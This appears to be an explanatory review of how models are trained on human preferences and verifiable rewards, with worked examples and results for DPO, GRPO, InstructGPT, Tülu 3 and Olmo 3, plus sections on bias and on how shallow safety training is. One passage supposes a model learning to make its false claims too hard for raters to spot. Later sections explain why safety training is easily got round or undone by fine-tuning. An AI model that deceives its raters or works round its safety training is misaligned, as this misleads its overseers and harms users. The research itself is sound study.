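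$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01, and dividing by their sum, 3.42, gives the second row of the table.

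| Policy | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.86 | 1.95 |
| Always answer C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

Always giving answer C earns the most reward, but at β = 1 it scores only 3.00 − 2.30 = 0.70 on the full objective. The reference model already scores 0.60, and the highest possible score is 1.23.

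Ideal RLHF therefore reweights answers that the reference model could already give. A finite reward multiplies an answer's probability by a positive number, so it can make the answer rare but not reduce its probability to zero. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and that answer's reward is 5 points below every other answer's. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the harmful answer about once in 1,300 attempts. An answer that the reference model could never give would stay impossible however high its reward. In practice, a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, but an extremely unlikely answer needs a correspondingly large reward advantage to become common.

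Real training differs from this ideal. With InstructGPT's low β of 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply an answer's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the optimal policy would almost always give one of the top-scoring answers. The training run was probably much too short to reach that optimum, since the policy wrote only about eight answers for each of its 31,000 prompts. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Raising the probability of one answer can therefore change answers to other prompts, including ones not used in training.

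### RLHF as Bayesian inference

The formula for the optimum resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. In the example, the reference model's odds of C over A are 1 to 6. The rewards multiply those odds by about 20, making the final odds about 3.3 to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the right way to understand the method is to treat the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training then approximates the posterior, the distribution that results from combining them. The mathematics is uncontroversial. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known from research that treats control as an inference problem.

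Korbak, Perez and Buckley's main argument is that without the KL penalty, the best policy would give only the answer with the highest reward, or share its probability among several if they tied. They call this distribution collapse and cite reports of repetitive or less fluent text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it, and nobody would want a language model that could write only one text.

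One objection to keeping a full distribution of outputs is that a person who asks for a translation usually wants only the best one. The reply is that the distribution also lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

They also point to a method that minimises a slightly different divergence from a target distribution and performs comparably to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This method works even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, while maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches the target distribution.

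Some evidence suggests that the explicit KL penalty matters less than this account implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. The penalty can produce a higher reward-model score at the same divergence, but without improving true quality. Staying near the reference model still matters with either method, although early stopping does not guarantee the particular distribution in the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

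The Bayesian view separates two ways training can fail. Developers may choose the wrong target, for instance because the reward model is biased, or training may approximate the right target badly. The Bayesian view also allows targets that no finite reward could specify. If a dialogue system must never swear, the target can give every answer containing a swear word zero probability and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Developers can sample from that target without retraining the model, by discarding any answer that contains a swear word and generating another.

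### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the optimum to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the equation that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy. Z(x) makes that equation hard to use because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers to a prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels:

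$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The three-answer example confirms this. At β = 1, answer C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.587, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 1.77. Answer A's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.175, which gives −1.23. The two logarithms differ by 3, which is also the difference between the answers' rewards.

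DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the human comparisons. This is the same loss used to train a reward model, except that β times the logarithm of each ratio replaces the reward.

The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the predicted probability rises to 0.8 at β = 1 and the loss falls to 0.22. The gradient gives more weight to comparisons that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

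DPO is simpler than PPO because it needs no separate reward model or value function, and the policy does not have to generate text during training. In the DPO paper's tests, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of direct comparisons. In a simpler task where the true reward was known, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. Both methods have the same objective, so this suggests that PPO was worse at optimising it.

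These results are not conclusive. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, and the comparison with PPO on dialogue was weak. The researchers could not get an existing PPO model to outperform its base model on that task, so they used a different method as a stand-in.

DPO's main limitation is that it learns from a fixed set of answers, usually written by an earlier model. As the policy changes, it may start to write answers unlike any in the data, and the data will have no comparisons for judging them. In PPO, a reward model scores the policy's new answers during training, though it may also be unreliable on unfamiliar text. PPO can also learn from prompts that have no human comparisons.

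The DPO loss also depends only on how much the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred answer's probability fell to half its original value and the rejected answer's fell to an eighth, the loss would be the same 0.22 as before. The lost probability would go to other answers, which raters may never have seen.

Developers can reduce these problems by collecting new comparisons during training, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call online RLHF in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In the version they describe, the current policy writes two answers, a judge picks one, and a DPO-like update follows. They add a term that encourages the policy to explore when new comparisons are available and makes it more cautious when the data is fixed. Ouyang and colleagues note that they could also alternate between collecting comparisons and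 training, and some of their comparisons came from models already trained with PPO.

### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can improve answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives answer C 10 percent of the time. The chance that C appears at least once, and is therefore chosen, is 34 percent with four samples and 81 percent with sixteen.

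Only the order of the rewards matters here, so the result would be the same if C's reward were 30 instead of 3. The method is also a useful test of a reward model, because failures of reinforcement learning can't affect the result. Its drawback is that the model has to write n answers every time someone uses it, which Rafailov and colleagues consider impractical even for moderate n. In their dialogue test, the benefit stopped growing at about 128 samples.

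### Group relative policy optimisation

Comparing several answers to one prompt can also simplify PPO. The value function is difficult to train because, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, a language model typically receives its reward only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value function's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers. The advantage of answer i is

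$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times, gets it right twice and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipping. The KL penalty usually goes directly into the loss instead of being subtracted from the reward.

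GRPO saves the memory that the value function would need, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often have to sample many more answers per prompt, since each advantage depends on the rest of the group. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each prompt counts. Rare successes have a larger effect, since a single success in eight attempts would have an advantage of 2.65.

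After this training, the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH problems.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward success directly instead of predicting what raters would prefer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for mathematics: a program called a verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if they aren't. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For code, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which rewards a proposed repair according to how it compares with the known correct one. That check is less reliable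 because two programmers may fix the same bug in different ways.

Both GRPO and PPO can use scores from either a reward model or a verifier. Verifiable rewards weaken one reason for a KL penalty. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on, but a program that checks whether a sum is correct works equally well on unfamiliar answers. Some developers therefore drop the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does when training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools. The penalty's other purpose, preserving variety, still applies.

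How well the optimal policy performs still depends on the reference model's abilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the reference model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the optimal policy solves it more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, the optimal policy succeeds only about 2 percent of the time. Even that would be hard to reach in practice, because a group of eight attempts would almost never include a correct one to reinforce. The Olmo team's decision to include written-out reasoning in midtraining therefore makes sense, as it should make successful attempts more common before reinforcement learning begins.

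A verifier also checks much less than a human rater does. It can confirm that a final answer is 42 even when the reasoning behind it is wrong or unreadable, and it cannot check whether advice is tactful or a refusal is justified. For faults such as offensive language, developers still depend on ratings from humans or from AI judges that stand in for them.

### The order of stages in current pipelines

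A single training process now often uses both ratings and verifiable rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that RLHF and RLVR have improved language models' safety, reasoning and ability to follow instructions.

The Olmo 3 recipe puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, as the same institute's Tülu 3 recipe did in 2024. Each stage makes the next one easier. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests. DPO then makes better answers more common with little compute, so the model needs fewer attempts during RLVR to find answers worth reinforcing.

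Other developers have changed the first stage. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) highlights DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which developed long written reasoning through reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. DeepSeek-R1, the main release, first received a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on examples of such reasoning, called a cold start. DeepSeek then trained smaller models to imitate the large one's reasoning, which according to the survey worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Imitation can give a small model solutions that it would almost never find by sampling its own answers.

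## How much does training on ratings improve a model, and what does it fail to improve?

The best-documented results for training on human ratings still come from InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had excluded from training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 percent of the time.

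Those prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since customers had written them for models that follow instructions. The researchers therefore also tried GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix of worked examples that makes a base model more likely to answer a request rather than continue it. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and they used the one that scored highest with the reward model. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's output 71 percent of the time. The overall pattern also held on prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3.

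Contractors even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. The small model scored far below GPT-3 on reading comprehension, so it had hardly become more capable in general. But 57 percent of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing or for ideas, and a model gains a lot on such prompts just by attempting the task.

The InstructGPT models also invented less than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, contractors found invented information in 41 percent of GPT-3's answers and 21 percent of InstructGPT's. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many about common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Automatic scoring rated 25 percent of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 69 percent for the largest InstructGPT model. The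 smallest InstructGPT model, however, gave slightly fewer true answers than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT still made some simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data contained too few questions with false premises. The model also performed poorly on instructions that set several conditions at once, such as a request to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

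### When the same raters train and judge a model

Most of the preference results come from the same contractors who supplied the training data. A high win rate therefore shows that training moved the model towards these contractors' preferences, not necessarily that its answers got better. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with the contractors, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But a blind spot shared by both groups would affect both the training and the test.

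If a model makes ten kinds of false claim and raters can recognise six of them, training on their ratings could eliminate those six. The raters would then find no errors, although four kinds remained. They would also find none if the model had instead learned to make its false claims too hard for them to recognise.

The contractors were also not the users, so they had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. They could not see how the customer would use the answer, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. At first the researchers asked them to flag potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how the answers would be used.

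The results on invented content are less vulnerable to this problem because a rater can check a summary against its source. The TruthfulQA results are also less vulnerable, since the questions did not come from OpenAI's customers and the scoring did not depend on which answer a contractor liked. Both sets of results are evidence that truthfulness improved, though neither covers the long, specialised answers that raters find hardest to check.

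### Example answers and ratings

Part of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 came from SFT, before any training on ratings. Raters ranked GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then the SFT model, and ranked the models trained with PPO highest. In direct comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73 percent of the time.

The training stages differ more on TruthfulQA. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28 to 52 percent, but many of the additional true answers were uninformative, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25 to 27 percent. PPO raised that share to 75 percent, or 69 percent with the added pretraining term.

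This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback, because contractors ranked answers to far more prompts than they wrote examples for, and PPO used yet more prompts. More examples might have closed some of the gap, but they would have needed to resemble what customers wanted. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, InstructGPT beat the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time.

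Teams with open training pipelines now publish results after every stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3* for models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, as did Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3.1 Instruct. The teams used different test settings, so the scores below can be compared only within each model.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Olmo 3.1 32B: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
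|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety (average of several tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

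Preference training improved chat by far the most, adding 21 points for Tülu 3 and 27 for Olmo. The larger Tülu 3 models also gained about 20 points or more. Mathematics improved substantially, but knowledge improved only slightly.

Both recipes used synthetic comparisons, so these results measure the effect of preference training in general, not the value of human ratings. Language models made some of the judgements in Olmo's preference data, and AlpacaEval also uses a language model to decide which of two answers is better. Some of the gain in chat may therefore reflect preferences that these judges share. Shared preferences cannot explain the gains in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong.

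Ettinger and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of comparing answers from the effect of seeing good ones. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already been through SFT. For each prompt, they collected one answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. More SFT on the larger model's answers lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

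The team thinks this probably happened because the larger model's answers were weaker than the examples already in the SFT data, so copying them made the model worse. Contrasting them with much worse answers still showed the model a useful direction for improvement. After DPO, the model was also more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make it give the same correct answers more consistently. In a separate test, the model scored 71.9 when RLVR directly followed SFT and 74.1 when RLVR followed DPO, although these figures come from single runs.

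Safety is the exception in the table, and it fell during DPO in all three sizes of Tülu 3. A shortage of safety prompts is an unlikely cause in Olmo's case, since they made up about 5 percent of its SFT data and 10 percent of its preference data. Learning to prefer a less safe model's answers is a more plausible cause. Many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, which scored 81.6 on the same safety tests, compared with Olmo's 92.1 after SFT. But the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model's score hardly changed during DPO, going from 89.5 to 89.9, so this can't be the whole explanation.

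### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax on their 175-billion-parameter models with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table includes PPO-ptx, their remedy, which mixes pretraining text back into training. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
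| SQuAD v2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuAD v2 when the prompt contained examples and about four-fifths of it when the prompt contained none. On DROP, without examples in the prompt, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost.

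Most of the loss on DROP without examples, nearly 12 points, had already occurred during SFT, before training on ratings. With examples in the prompt, the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3, so it had evidently kept much of the skill but stopped answering in the expected form. DROP's score measures how closely the words of an answer match a short reference such as "25 to 44", so a full, helpful sentence can lose points even when it is right.

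The loss in benchmark performance also depends on how long training lasts. When the researchers doubled the length of the PPO-ptx run for their smallest model, its scores on DROP and SQuAD v2 started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them.

It is harder to say whether recent models still have an alignment tax, because neither Tülu 3's nor Olmo 3's stage-by-stage results include the base model. The closest comparison is on MMLU, where the Olmo base model scored 76.2 and the finished Instruct model 80.9, but the team tested them with different suites. Changes between SFT and DPO are mixed and mostly small. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model lost 3 points on DROP, while the 8-billion-parameter one gained 1. The largest Tülu 3 model fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on MATH after DPO, then reached 67.3 after RLVR. These results show no drop between SFT and DPO close to the 14-point fall on SQuAD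 v2 between InstructGPT's SFT and PPO models, although they would not show a loss during SFT itself.

The clearer trade-off in these pipelines is between different aims of post-training. RLVR erased 10 of the 27 points that Olmo 3.1 Instruct had gained on AlpacaEval. A longer run raised the Olmo reasoning model's score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on verifiable instructions alone made the model worse at chat, and that mixing in other tasks, including chat answers scored by a language model, largely prevented this.

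### Toxicity and bias

Whether InstructGPT produces less toxic text than GPT-3 depends on the instructions in the prompt. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it had no advantage. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for biased output, the average toxicity score was 0.40 for the largest InstructGPT model and 0.29 for GPT-3. Training had made the model better at following instructions about tone, including harmful ones, but had done little to reduce toxicity when the prompt didn't specify a tone. This fits the contractors' guidelines for labelling training data, which put helpfulness before harmlessness.

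Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least. The researchers suggest that the continuations may have been very short or degenerate. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the text is also worth reading.

InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Each test uses pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype and measures how evenly the model divides probability between the two. A model with no preference scores 1 bit. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413, about what a 92 to 8 split would produce. On Winogender, they scored 0.735 and 0.737. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its scores, which counts as more bias. The measure is crude, though, because it penalises any strong preference, even one for the non-stereotypical sentence.

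### Dialect prejudice

A model may avoid insulting a group by name and still treat its members worse. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by adapting the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann's team instead gave language models text in African American English or Standardized American English and never mentioned race.

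The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation that kept its meaning, and 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. In one pair, the tweets begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The pairs isolate the effect of grammar and vocabulary, while the unpaired tweets are closer to what an employer's screening software might process. Paired and unpaired tweets gave largely similar results across 12 versions of five models.

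The adjectives came from a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 most strongly associated with African American English were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the studies of 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the models associated them with much more favourable adjectives.

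Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time for African American English and 62.1 percent for the standard dialect. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for the standard dialect. No court would decide a case this way, so these figures show a bias but don't predict its size in practice. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing does not adequately explain the results.

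To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its RLHF-trained successor. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with each group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when African Americans were named explicitly, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of African American English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

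The widening gap is solid evidence that overt improvement is a poor guide to covert improvement. The paper's discussion overstates the results when it adds that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, because the paper's own test found no significant difference. The test doesn't rule out an effect either, since the reported averages and spreads allow for a change anywhere from about 0.3 points worse to 0.55 points better. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than their use of feedback.

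Two later studies found similar prejudice in other settings, but neither isolates the effect of human feedback. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than the standard American dialect, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. The stereotypes differed between dialects, which again counts against a general dislike of non-standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote matched tweets, and found more bias when a model saw both versions together than when it rated each alone.

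Ratings might miss dialect prejudice partly because raters compare answers to a single prompt, whereas the prejudice is a difference between the answers to two prompts that say the same thing in different dialects. Each answer may look reasonable on its own, so a rater has no reason to mark it down. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

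Training on ratings may even add to a model's bias against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models tended to score text in the dialect lower and were on average 4 percent less accurate on it. Filters for pretraining data also remove a disproportionate amount of writing in the dialect, according to the same paper. Such writing makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets, which leaves a model few examples of how the dialect's speakers actually write.

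## Does the correction remove what pretraining taught, or only suppress it?

If a model used to write insults and now almost never does, training may have removed the behaviour by changing the parts of the network that produced it. Or training may have only suppressed it, leaving those parts intact but keeping them from affecting the output. Ordinary answers look the same either way, so researchers need other tests to tell which happened.

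Researchers can look inside the network for the old mechanism, or train the model further and measure how little training brings the behaviour back. The retraining test needs a baseline, because any capable model will learn to be rude from enough rude examples. In *DETER* (2026), models pretrained on data with medical text filtered out needed about as much fine-tuning to catch up on that text as models that had learned it and then gone through a standard unlearning method. The amount of retraining alone therefore can't show whether old knowledge survived.

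### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism learned in pretraining in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer has 4,096 neurons of the type they studied. When the model's internal state resembles a neuron's key vector, the neuron adds a multiple of its value vector to that state, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

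To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's internal state. The probe was right 94 percent of the time. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's final internal state lowered its average toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

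Next, the team trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The toxic neurons responded less because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the internal state away from the regions where those neurons respond. When the researchers made seven of the neurons respond more readily, toxicity went back up to 0.458.

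This is good evidence that the vectors could still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by keeping the model from activating them, because strengthening the same neurons would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. In the original model, they changed only these neurons, setting them to their activity levels after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting those neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. In GPT-2 medium, changing the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The figure was 17 percent in Mistral-7B, 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

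Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Just over half of the shifts moved the internal state away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, with a net reduction. When the researchers copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the original models, toxicity fell more than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. These reductions are partly a result of selection, since the researchers chose only neurons that had moved away from toxicity.

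The two teams therefore disagree about how DPO suppresses toxicity, but neither found that it had removed the mechanism. In all four models Yang and colleagues tested, the value vectors after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before it. They conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them. Both teams rely on a single direction to represent toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another.

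### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Researchers have to infer what a model trained on natural language could do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by building small models whose abilities they knew. They wrote some abilities directly into a network's weights and trained other networks on strings generated by a formal grammar.

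One of the tasks Jain and colleagues studied was counting letters. Suppose a model can count the letter *a*, and fine-tuning teaches it to count *b* instead. If every fine-tuning example contains exactly three more *b*'s than *a*'s, the model can get every answer right by counting the *a*'s as before and adding three. It has then only added a small step to its old skill, though it seems to have replaced that skill with a new one. They call the added step a wrapper.

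They found that fine-tuning usually produced wrappers and rarely altered the underlying ability. A probe could still read the old answer from inside the network. Deleting a few weights or neurons, or briefly training on some of the original data, often restored the model's ability to perform its original task. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories. They warn that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove its safety wrapper.

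The letter-counting example especially favors learning a wrapper because a shortcut gives the right answer every time. The researchers also used learning rates (the size of each training step) that were often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. Such rates are normal for fine-tuning, but the results don't show what longer or more forceful training would do.

Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in a few places in the second half of the network, whereas DPO had made tiny changes everywhere. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from DPO's KL penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this penalty, so it can make large changes in one place.

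Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, distinguish three things that can happen to information the reward no longer requires. Training can erase it, keep it but stop using it for decisions, or keep using it in a weaker form. In their controlled experiments, post-training mostly did the second or third. It erased information only after prolonged weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a network's parameters, and only when the information was useless for both the reward and next-token prediction. Information about toxic language is unlikely to be useless in this way, because a model needs to distinguish an insult from a compliment both to predict ordinary text and to respond well to a user who has been insulted.

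### Refusals in the first few tokens

Suppression can be shallow in another sense, by affecting only the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. On a benchmark of 330 such requests, the Llama model began 96 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

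The first few words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The researchers gave the same requests to the base models, which had received no safety training, and made each answer begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent for Llama and from 85 to 1 percent for Gemma. The base models had already learned in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make harmful answers rare just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

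One study compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base models at each position in prewritten harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A change to the first token alone can suppress a whole answer. If training cuts that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0005, the answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens, given those before them, stay the same. Such shallow suppression helps explain why people who try to circumvent a model's safety training often succeed.

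Both main stages of post-training encourage this shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the examples, and they don't naturally produce half of a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a policy that reliably begins with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty for them.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this with 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They mixed these with harmless instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. After this training, the Llama model differed from its base model much further into harmful answers and better resisted all three kinds of attack they tested. Its win rate on a general chat benchmark fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The depth of the correction therefore depends partly on the training data, and developers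 can increase it.

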